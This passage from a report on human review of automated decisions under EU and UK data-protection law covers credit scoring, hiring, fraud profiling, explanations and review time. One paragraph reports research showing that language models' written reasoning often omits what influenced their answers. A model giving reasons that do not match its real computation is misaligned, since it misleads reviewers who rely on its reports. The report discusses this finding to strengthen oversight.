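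Because the Court treated the score as the decision, nothing the bank's employees did later could make that decision less automated. Under this reasoning, their conduct matters only to how much the score affects applicants. If they regularly lent to people with low scores, the effect would be much smaller, and SCHUFA might not have taken a decision at all.

The Court also explained the consequences of treating the score as mere preparation and only the bank's refusal as a decision. Someone in OQ's position could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally does not have that information. Article 22 would then offer little protection against the calculation that in practice determined the refusal, and companies could avoid the article by dividing the work between them.

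As a result, such scoring needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how scores are used, not how they are calculated. Any statute that authorises the scoring must include a right to human intervention by the organisation responsible, so someone at the agency has to be able to reconsider the score, which a loan officer who knows only the number cannot do.

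### What "draws strongly" covers

The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not set a percentage for it. Its meaning is easiest to test on three lenders that buy the same score.

One lender refuses every applicant who scores below the cut-off. SCHUFA plainly covers this case, even if an employee signs each refusal. The Court did not decide whether a refusal like this is also an automated decision, separate from the score, but it would be under the 2018 guidelines on token involvement.

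Another lender usually follows the score, refusing, say, 850 of 1,000 applicants below the cut-off and accepting 150. How the 150 got their loans matters more than whether 85 per cent is "almost all". If officers opened all 1,000 files and accepted the 150 because their payslips were good, the lender has a fair argument that people decided, even though they mostly agreed with the score. If the 150 are instead the applicants who phoned to complain, the score determined the other 850 outcomes, although the lender would report the same override rate.

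The last lender treats the score as one factor alongside income, rent and existing debts. If an officer weighs these factors, the score probably does not play a determining role, but the lender should check this. It could give the same 100 low-scoring files to two groups of officers, one with the score and one without. If the group with the score refuses 80 and the group without it refuses 75, the score has little effect. If the group without it refuses only 30, the score is determining most of the refusals, regardless of the lending policy. If software combines the factors, the agency's score may no longer be decisive, but the lender is then making an automated decision of its own.

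The same score can count as a decision when one client uses it but not when another does, so a credit agency cannot tell whether Article 22 applies to its work without asking how its clients use its scores. Çapkurt sees this as the weak point of Article 22. In SCHUFA, the court proceedings made the effect of a low score clear. But where nobody records how a score influences the person who receives it, neither the applicant nor a judge can easily show that the article applies.

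### People who never reach the reviewer

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, published two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale (2021) examined how Article 22 applies to a process with several stages, some automatic and some manual. They called this multi-stage profiling and described five complications, most of which arise in the example of the 1,000 loan applications.

An organisation may provide adequate human input in general and still leave some people without any. The lender can truthfully say that a loan officer handles difficult cases, but this does not help the 300 applicants whom the software excluded earlier. However careful the officer is, those applicants cannot get a loan, because their files never reach the officer. Binns and Veale add that focusing on the final step may distract from earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the paper in the online law journal Jotwell (2022),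 gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer would be willing to pay. The estimate can inform a decision about insurance or housing without Article 22 applying, because a person makes the final decision.

It is also unclear where the decision is made, and whether its effects must actually occur or need only be possible. The cut-off did not harm the 700 applicants who passed it. If only actual effects count, Article 22 protects just the applicants whom the cut-off excluded, and the lender cannot identify them until the software has run. If possible effects count, the lender needs an exception for all 920 applicants before it runs the software. This second reading seems more workable.

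Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. In SCHUFA, the court has since settled where the decision is made when a score nearly always determines the outcome. The judgment does not deal with rankings, but its reasoning applies to them fairly easily. The recruiter in the earlier hiring example opened only the top 40 files, and so relied on the ranking for the other 360 applicants at least as heavily as the banks relied on SCHUFA's score.

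More than 30 British employers described their use of automation to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that employers mostly used automation in the early stages of hiring. Rejected candidates are least likely to meet a recruiter at these stages.

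The reviewer has to be able to change the outcome before it applies to the candidate, and a person who reads a shortlist changes nothing for candidates who aren't on it. Another law firm's account, Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, suggests that many employers will have assumed they were covered because a recruiter or manager reviews a shortlist at some point.

The ICO also expects employers to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. If a recruiter reads some low-ranked applications, but only on quiet days, low-ranked candidates who apply on busy days still receive a solely automated decision.

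The findings come from employers who volunteered to talk, not from an audit, and the ICO's summary does not give the number that had the problem. Employers who volunteer to describe their hiring to a regulator are probably not the most careless, so the problem could well be more common elsewhere. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and all committed to acting on its recommendations.

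### Selection for inspection: the Dutch dispute

In fraud and tax checks, software usually lets most cases through and sends the suspicious ones to an official. The people who may lose money therefore reach a reviewer, unlike job applicants whom software screens out. Lawyers in the Netherlands disagree about whether selecting someone for review already counts as a decision about them.

In March 2024 the Dutch state's own lawyers advised that when a profiling tool selects someone for extra checks, this is probably a solely automated decision with a significant effect. Çapkurt describes the alarm this caused in the government. Dutch law exempts automated decisions by public bodies from the prohibition in Article 22, but not if they are based on profiling, and no sector had its own statute permitting such decisions. If the lawyers were right, public bodies across the country were using risk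 profiling unlawfully.

The government asked the Dutch data-protection authority for a second view and received a much more permissive one in October 2024. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) starts by defining a decision broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for someone. The limit is whether those consequences are significant, which the authority judges by what a type of decision could do to people, and not only by what it did in the case at hand.

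The AP applied this to income-tax returns. The tax office's software uses selection rules to pick out returns for a manual check, for example because first-time home owners often make mistakes. There are three situations to consider:

- If no rule picks out the return, software issues the tax assessment without anyone looking at it. The assessment has legal effect, but in the AP's view it does not rest on profiling, because it follows the facts in the return. The Dutch exemption therefore applies, and general administrative law provides enough safeguards.
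- If a rule does pick out the return, an official checks whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this taxpayer. The resulting assessment is not solely automated, provided that the official knows how the rule works.
- The selection may also have effects of its own. Extra questions, delay and even a full audit of a business's books are not normally significant. They may become so if the software picks out the same person year after year, or if the tax office automatically stores the flag or shares it with other bodies.

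From this the AP derived five conditions under which a public body may select cases by risk without a special statute. The body must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically for discrimination afterwards. The selection may have no consequences until an official has intervened meaningfully, and it may not automatically have other significant effects. The person must also be able to learn of the selection, at the latest when the final decision arrives. If the computer in effect determines whose home an official visits, and the official does not know how it selects homes, the visit results from a solely automated decision.

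The district court in The Hague had taken flags more seriously in 2020, when it examined SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. It agreed that submitting a risk report on someone significantly affected them, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts, but left open whether Article 22 applied, because it could decide the case on the right to private life. The court's position may be compatible with the AP's, since the AP also treats a flag as significant if agencies keep it or pass it on.

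Çapkurt objects that three of the five conditions, those on discrimination and transparency, have no bearing on whether a decision is solely automated. The condition about the official is relevant, but Çapkurt argues that the AP should consider how far the score determines what the official does, as in SCHUFA, rather than how well the official understands the tool. Çapkurt also disputes that a greater chance of a check is harmless. If a profile alone triggers an investigation, opening that investigation is probably a solely automated decision. Even where Article 22 does not apply, the right to private life requires a sufficiently precise legal basis for the profiling.

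Çapkurt seems right about the legal test, because an official can understand a tool perfectly and still follow it every time. But one of the article's cases shows why understanding matters. Until 2020 the Dutch benefits agency used a machine-learned model to find risky claims for childcare and rent benefits. Officials received the high-scoring files without knowing why the model had selected them. They later told investigators from the accountancy firm PwC that they may have searched the evidence extra carefully for something to confirm the score. An official who knew why a file was selected could at least have checked that reason and stopped there.

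The government maintained that staff always made the decision on the benefit itself. That may be true, but the agency also used the scores to select addresses for investigation. It put forward 561 addresses in joint projects with other bodies, and for 56 of them the score was the only reason. PwC could not establish whether investigations that drew on the scores had led the agency to stop anyone's benefits.

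The decision is much easier to trace in Amsterdam's Smart Check. Between April and August 2023, the city's model scored 1,582 applications for social assistance and marked 408 as worth investigating. Staff answered a six-question checklist for each of the 408, including whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. They could send the application on to an enforcement specialist or back to the ordinary caseworker, but the caseworker made the final decision either way. Çapkurt concludes that the score probably did not determine what officials did. The city could not rule out bias with certainty, so it dropped the model, even though the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process.

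In July 2025, the government defended the AP's advice in answers to a member of parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). It conceded that the meaning of "meaningful" is not finally settled, and agreed that without clear documentation of a tool's influence, it is practically impossible to tell whether a decision rests on profiling alone. But it refused to publish a list of all the state's profiling algorithms, arguing that tools which meet the AP's conditions fall outside the prohibition. This is circular, because parliament would need such a list to find out which tools meet the conditions.

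### Deciding which steps need a reviewer

With the marked trace in hand, an organisation can go through its process in the following order.

1. For each marked step, write down what happens to the person if nobody intervenes afterwards. If the answer is a refusal, a rejection or a loss of money, a reviewer should see the case before it takes effect. The alternative is to rely on a legal exception and offer review on request. The lender in the example would have to choose between these for the 220 people below its cut-off.
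2. Treat a ranking as an exclusion for everyone below the point where people stop reading.
3. Where software sends people for inspection, put the reviewer before the first intrusive act, such as a home visit. A reviewer who appears only at the final decision comes too late to prevent it.
4. Ask whether a later reviewer could bring an excluded person back. If not, move the reviewer forward or change the step. The lender could ask the 80 people with unmatched addresses for a utility bill, which would probably help them more than a reviewer who has only the same faulty register.
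5. Find out where else the output goes. If another team or agency receives the flag, either stop the transfer or trace what that team does with it as well.
6. Have someone review a sample of the rejections that no person saw.

The sample should be random, and the reviewer should not see the scores. Suppose an employer's software has rejected 360 applicants and a recruiter reads 60 of their applications. If the recruiter finds nobody who deserved to go through, up to about 16 such people could still be among the 360. If there were 17 or more, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them over 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that the recruiter can recognise a good application. Extra checks just below the cut-off are also useful, but the employer should count them separately because errors may be more common there than among the rejections as a whole.

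The employer still needs whatever exception or safeguards the law requires for the other 300 rejections, because sampling does not make them human decisions. Sampling does show whether the step is rejecting the wrong people. If the recruiter finds three wrong rejections among the 60, the best estimate for the whole group of 360 is 18. The employer should then have someone read the remaining 300 applications, since correcting only the three would leave about 15 people wrongly rejected.

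## Check whether a reviewer can question the model's output

A reviewer can receive a case in good time and still have nothing to examine. Suppose the welfare agency's system scores each claim by applying several thousand small rules to 300 facts about it, and each rule moves the score slightly up or down. The developer could print out every rule and still be unable to explain in a sentence why one woman's claim scored 0.81. The reviewer would see the score, but nobody at the agency could tell them how the system reached it. Engineers call such a model opaque.

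Opacity differs from secrecy. A supplier may understand its model but refuse to disclose how it works, in which case a court can order disclosure. A court order is less useful if the model is opaque and nobody has an explanation to disclose. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with opacity in a 2022 case about air passengers, and with secrecy in a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract.

### The passenger-data judgment

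The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's law on air-passenger data, which puts a 2016 EU directive into effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive, but only by reading many limits into it.

Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state, the passenger information unit. Software checks every passenger against databases and "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles of suspicious travel. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who takes a route known for drug trafficking, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash. An officer in the unit must review each hit individually "by non-automated means" before the unit may pass it on. The police or border authority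 that receives it may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger on the automated result alone.

The Court relied on a Commission working document showing that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people the software identified were incorrect matches. This share, about 83 per cent, is close to the one in the invented welfare example, where the software was also looking for something rare.

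The Court accepted the system anyway, because it had identified some real suspects, but held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. A false hit enters the statistics only if an officer clears it, so the five-in-six figure is good evidence that officers discard hits, but not that they discard the right ones.

More recent German figures have the same limitation. According to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, a parliamentary paper, comparing passengers with police databases produced 207,409 technical hits in 2024. Officers discarded more than half and passed on about 90,000 to the border authorities. But heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the federal criminal police, reports that nobody has evaluated the measures taken after 67,059 extractions of passenger data from searches for objects, so it is unclear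 how many were worth passing on.

### What the officer has to check

Because so much depends on the review, the Court of Justice requires member states to lay down clear and precise rules for the officers who carry it out, so that practice within a unit is uniform. The unit needs objective criteria for checking whether the hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and, separately, whether the processing was free of discrimination.

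The officer may forward a hit only if the review finds something that supports a reasonable suspicion, so the default favours the passenger. The authorities must also, where applicable, prefer the officer's result to the software's. The unit must document both the review and the automated processing, and needs enough staff and equipment to do the work.

Some of the requirements apply to the profiles rather than the officer. The profiles must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and the unit must revise them regularly to reduce false positives. If a profile includes only suspicious features, the officer has to identify every innocent explanation independently.

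Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once a case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

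The Court did not write the review criteria. Thönnes doubts in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022) that any criteria could make up for such a high rate of false hits. Thönnes had worked on a similar case against the directive for a German campaign group, but the complaint about missing guidance is fair. Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula add in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that officers may accept hits more readily when the hits fit their own stereotypes, which is harder to spot than ordinary automation bias.

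A usable criterion would need to lead different officers to the same answer. For the drug-route profile, a unit could require at least one fact about the traveller that points to an offence and is not part of the profile. An instruction to "assess whether the hit appears plausible" would not be enough, because a last-minute cash ticket on a trafficking route always looks plausible to someone who has just read the profile. The unit could test its wording by giving the same 20 files to two officers and comparing their answers.

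### Models that change in use and models nobody can read

The Court of Justice also held that, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, a unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". Separately, the Court argued that if nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, individual review could become redundant, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In particular, they might be unable to show that a result was discriminatory.

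These two objections apply to different systems, though people often conflate them. A model that adjusts its weights after every flight may score the same passenger differently on Monday and Friday, and by the time a judge asks about Monday's hit, the weights that produced it may be gone. This model fails the "pre-determined" test even if it is simple enough to read at any given moment.

A model that engineers trained and then froze gives the same passenger the same score every time, and the unit can keep a copy for the court. Machine learning produced the model, but it does not modify itself in use, so the Court's first objection hardly applies. The objection about opacity still applies in full if the model contains thousands of interacting rules, but neither objection does if the model is a list of eight features with a fixed number of points for each.

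Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the unit trains a new version every month and a manager approves it after seeing that accuracy has risen from 71 to 73 per cent. The manager has intervened but has not reviewed the criteria or the weights, which was the Court's concern. The manager should at least see which features have gained or lost influence and which passengers the new version would flag that the old one did not.

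Gerards finds the Court's wording ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning only under very strict conditions. Thönnes also rejects the view that the judgment is a blanket ban, and warns that security agencies could get around it by choosing a system with some human involvement in its training. Both readings seem better than the simplified claim that the Court banned machine learning.

The argument from "pre-determined" is hard to extend beyond air travel, because the word comes from this directive. The GDPR has no equivalent, so a bank whose credit model updates itself breaks no rule of that kind. The argument from Article 47 could apply much more widely, since the Charter binds member states whenever they implement EU law. Daniel Mügge, in Verfassungsblog's *Squaring the triangle of fundamental rights concerns* (2023), suggests that "unexplainable AI" may therefore face limits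 in public policy generally.

That is plausible, with some reservations. The Court wrote that opacity "might" make a hit impossible to understand and "may" deprive people of a remedy, and it was discussing police suspicion based on hits that were mostly wrong. In its 2025 judgment on credit scoring, the Court treated complexity as something an organisation has to explain, and did not suggest that a complex model is unlawful in itself. The most defensible reading is that an organisation may use a fixed but opaque model outside the passenger system if it can still give people reasons they can contest and a court can examine. If it can't, Article 47 is a strong argument against the model.

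An officer who must drop every hit that the file does not support can do so without knowing why the software picked the passenger, so the claim that opacity makes review redundant is also too broad. Opacity is a bigger problem for the discrimination check, because the officer has little to review without being able to tell whether a hit came from the cash payment or from a proxy for ethnic origin.

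### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the explanation a person is owed

The leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had been made, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied a score that suggested very good credit standing.

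The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in 2019. The city authority enforcing the ruling then decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had given CK nothing new. She went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores produced by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check all this.

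The Luxembourg court took a different approach, holding that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person subject to a solely automated decision a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. Complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining. The right's main purpose is to let the person express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

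The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had held their current job for 14 months instead of 5. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is easy to understand, and the applicant may notice that they have actually held the job for 15 months. But it does not show that the 14-month threshold is sensible. A lender can also usually choose among many true counterfactuals, including ones that draw attention away from an embarrassing factor.

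The word "actually" is probably the most important one in the ruling. The explanation CK received did not fit the result the phone operator had acted on, and the Court held that the agency must explain how it reached the real result. An organisation can test whether its explanations fit its model's results. If it says that 14 months in the job would have changed the outcome, it can change only that input and run the model again. This works only if it has kept the version that made the decision, which is another reason to be wary of models that update themselves.

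The Court ruled that an agency that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake. The GDPR does not allow that, because a state may not decide the outcome of this weighing in advance. American judges have faced similar claims of secrecy over a sentencing score in *Loomis* and over teacher ratings in Houston.

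The judgment covers what an organisation owes a person after a solely automated decision, but not what a reviewer needs to make the decision themselves. An organisation that can explain a score to an applicant can give its reviewer the same explanation. If it has no such explanation, it will have trouble claiming that the reviewer understood the score.

In April 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions, which Hogan Lovells summarises in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Under the draft, organisations should describe the process in general terms before the decision and explain the individual result on request. That explanation should cover the data used, the weight of each factor in the decision and any intermediate scores or categories. Citing an Amsterdam court, the authority warns against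 vague words such as "may" and "possibly". An organisation that withholds information must name the specific interest it is protecting and tell the person that the explanation is limited, and why.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops that asked people with relevant expertise (psychologists and computer scientists) what they would want as reviewers. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to understand what the system was good and bad at, so that they could look for its likely mistakes. The request makes sense, although the workshops collected opinions and did not measure whether such information improves checking.

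For the welfare agency, the most important things on the screen are the original claim form, wage records, bank statements and letters. The system's summary of them is a poor substitute because it may repeat the system's mistake. The documents should be at least as easy to open as the score, since most reviewers will soon stop asking for bank statements if they need another department's permission to see them.

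The screen should also show the known error rate for flags like the one under review, for example "Of every 100 flags like this one, about 85 turned out to be correct." This gives the reviewer a reason to expect mistakes. An overall figure such as "95 per cent accurate" is nearly useless because it combines the few claims the system flagged with the many it rightly left alone. The error rate should come from checked cases, including a random sample, and be given separately for groups where the system does worse, such as claims from self-employed people.

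The reviewer can also examine the main factors behind the score. For an opaque model, engineers usually estimate these by changing or hiding inputs and measuring how the score changes. They might find that a late form added 0.12, three changes of address added 0.09 and an irregular income added 0.07. The reviewer can check whether each fact is true and whether it has an innocent explanation, such as a hospital stay that delayed the form. But these numbers are estimates. If people who move often also tend to live in certain districts, the method may attribute the district's effect to changes of address. Even a perfect list of factors shows only what moved the score, not whether the claim is wrong.

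The most common omission from these screens is the information the model lacked. The reviewer should know, for example, that the model has no access to medical letters or that its income data stop in March. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the score already reflects the claimant's new job, and may count it twice or not at all. A short list of missing sources, with the date of the last update, would be enough, and would also show the reviewer where to look first.

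### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that seeing the reasons for a model's outputs helps a reviewer spot the bad ones.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw outputs from both a standard model and one the researchers had deliberately skewed, for instance to make pneumonia likely for anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the output.

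| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0 per cent |
|---|---|
| Standard output | up 2.9 percentage points |
| Standard output with heat map | up 4.4 points |
| Skewed output | down 11.3 points |
| Skewed output with heat map | down 9.1 points |

The skewed outputs lowered performance by 11 points, and the heat maps recovered about 2 of those, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were trained professionals working in their own field, but they judged written cases rather than examining real patients.

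Replacing an opaque model with one that people can read in full may not fix the review either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help in a series of experiments. Some participants could see the model's factors and weights, while others saw only its output. Those who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting what it would do. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

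*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result. Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made participants less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. When checking remained laborious, people tended to skip it. Unlike most benefit claims, a maze has a right answer that anyone can verify by following the path, but people reviewing claims are probably also more likely to check the output when checking is easy. A reviewer can check "Late form, see page 4" in seconds, but not a bar chart of 20 weights.

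An organisation should not count an explanation as a safeguard until it has tested the explanation on its own reviewers. It could take 100 closed cases in which the machine output was known to be wrong in 30, show every reviewer the evidence and the output but only half of them the explanation, and count how many of the 30 wrong outputs each group corrects. It should also count how many of the 70 right outputs each group wrongly changes, because an explanation that makes reviewers distrust every output would otherwise look like a success.

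### When a language model writes the reasons

A growing number of systems produce a paragraph of reasons along with the score. For example, a language model might write that a claim "shows inconsistencies between declared income and spending". The model generates these reasons as text, and they need not describe the computation that produced the score, even if they read like a colleague's note and seem to explain the score.

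In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer, then checked how often the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, so an agency would need to repeat the test on the one it uses. In a benefits case, the "hint" could be a foreign surname or a previous official's remark in the file, and the written reasons might refer only to income.

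Readers find a language model's explanations persuasive even when they are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 80 people checked factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation were about as accurate as those who read passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and faster. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the passages did.

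Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a fluent paragraph would not be an adequate explanation if it did not describe the procedure actually applied. It may still give a reviewer a useful list of things to check. The safest design is to require every factual statement to link to the page of the file that supports it, and to have the reviewer open that page. For example, "inconsistencies between declared income and spending" should link to two figures in two documents, and the reviewer should disregard the statement if those links are missing. The agency can also test whether the surname or the old remark affects the score by removing it and running the case again.

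### One flag a reviewer can refute, and one nobody can

Suppose the agency's opaque model flags a claim as "income probably understated". The claimant has declared €1,150 a month from a part-time job. The reviewer checks the tax office's wage records, which show €1,150 for every month of the year. The bank statements match, apart from one deposit of €900. A signed note in the file shows that the claimant's sister lent her the money. A loan is not income under the agency's rules, so the reviewer clears the claim.

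The reviewer never found out why the model flagged the claim. It may have been the €900 or the claimant's postcode. The reason didn't matter, because the flag was about something that had already happened and would have left records the reviewer could get. Cash wages might not appear in those records, but a suspicion that nothing in the file supports is no reason to cut a benefit.

Now suppose the agency buys another tool, which predicts whether someone will commit benefit fraud in the next two years. It gives the same claimant a score of 0.81, and the agency's policy is to make anyone who scores above 0.75 wait six weeks for each payment. The supplier does not disclose the tool's inputs. The reviewer reads the whole file and finds every document in order.

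That does not refute the score, because the score does not measure anything about the documents. No record from the next two years exists yet. The reviewer knows that the claimant has just been offered a permanent job, but not whether the score already reflects it. If the score is accurate for the group, about 81 of every 100 people like her will commit fraud, and nothing in the file shows whether she is one of them. A reviewer who accepts or rejects the score is therefore guessing. Even waiting may not settle the matter, because if she commits no fraud, the agency can say that the delayed payments prevented it.

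Disclosing the main factors would help a little, since the reviewer could correct a wrong input. If all the inputs were right, the reviewer would still have no way to question the output. The agency could instead adopt the rule from the passenger-data judgment and impose the delay only when the file contains independent grounds for suspicion. This claimant's file contains none, so she would be paid on time, and the agency would use the 0.81 only to decide who gets a closer look.

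Before signing a contract, an agency can test whether reviewers will be able to question the tool's output. It can give a few experienced caseworkers 20 flagged files and ask them to write down what document or fact would show that each flag was wrong. If they can't name anything for most of the files, adding a reviewer won't protect the people the tool flags.

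## Work out whether reviewers have enough time

Even a reviewer who knows which document would refute a flag needs time to read it. An organisation can work out beforehand whether reviewers will have enough time by dividing their total hours by the number of cases and comparing the result with the time a competent person needs to read a file.

The rest of this report uses an invented benefits office as its example. The office receives 10,000 claims a month. Its model flags 1,000 of them as incorrect, and 600 of those flags are wrong. If a reviewer upholds a flag, the office cuts or stops the benefit. The reviewers have 100 hours a month for this work, or 6 minutes per flag. A sound review takes 45 minutes, so reviewing all 1,000 flags would take 750 hours.

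### What the office can do in 100 hours

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting how much AI output people have to check, gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. For the benefits office, V × L is 750 hours and C is 100 hours. The office can therefore review 133 flags properly, or 13 per cent. To review them all, it must review each one less thoroughly.

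The 45 minutes might consist of 10 for the claim form and letters, 15 for wage records and bank statements, 12 for phoning the claimant, and 8 for writing the reasons. In 6 minutes, a reviewer can read the flag and most of the form.

An office can measure L by timing experienced caseworkers on 30 closed files, with no quota. It can't use its existing time records, because they show how long people take when they have only 6 minutes. C should exclude leave, training and meetings, since a reviewer on a 160-hour monthly contract may have only 130 hours for files.

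Managers can easily miss the shortfall. Suppose reviewers who spend 6 minutes on each flag correct 120 of 600 wrong flags a month, a catch rate of 20 per cent. Managers see the 120 corrections and may conclude that the review works. The other 480 wrong flags look like confirmed incorrect claims.

An average can also mislead. If reviewers spend 1 minute on each of 900 flags and 51 minutes on each of the other 100, the average is still 6 minutes. That may be a sensible use of the time, but the office can't say that it reviewed the 900.

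### Evidence that less time means less scrutiny

Frakes and Wasserman studied patent examiners in the United States, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted to certain grades. According to Naito's summary, examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. The lost time is a plausible explanation, because promoted examiners are also more experienced, which should improve their work.

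The study does not measure reliance on AI, because patent examiners check what an applicant has written rather than a machine's output. In the maze experiments in the previous section, people did use AI and tended to skip laborious checks, but the experiments did not vary how many cases a person had to handle. A heavy caseload probably makes reviewers rely more on the machine, but the office would have to test on its own files how much more they rely on it with 6 minutes than with 45.

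### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

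At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have given five-minute reviews to only 1,200 of the claims.

Former executives said Cigna wanted the system because signing denials in batches made it worthwhile to refuse small claims. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without asking questions. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If each denial had required a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money on the change.

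Cigna also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified.

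Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx is simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra. It put PxDx denials at less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The Cigna Group adds on a separate fact page that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

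As Cigna describes it, PxDx learned nothing from past data, so it is not a machine-learned decision system. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds is not examining them, whatever produced the list. Although Cigna could argue that comparing two codes takes hardly any time, doing so isn't a medical judgement. According to the patients who sued, Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary.

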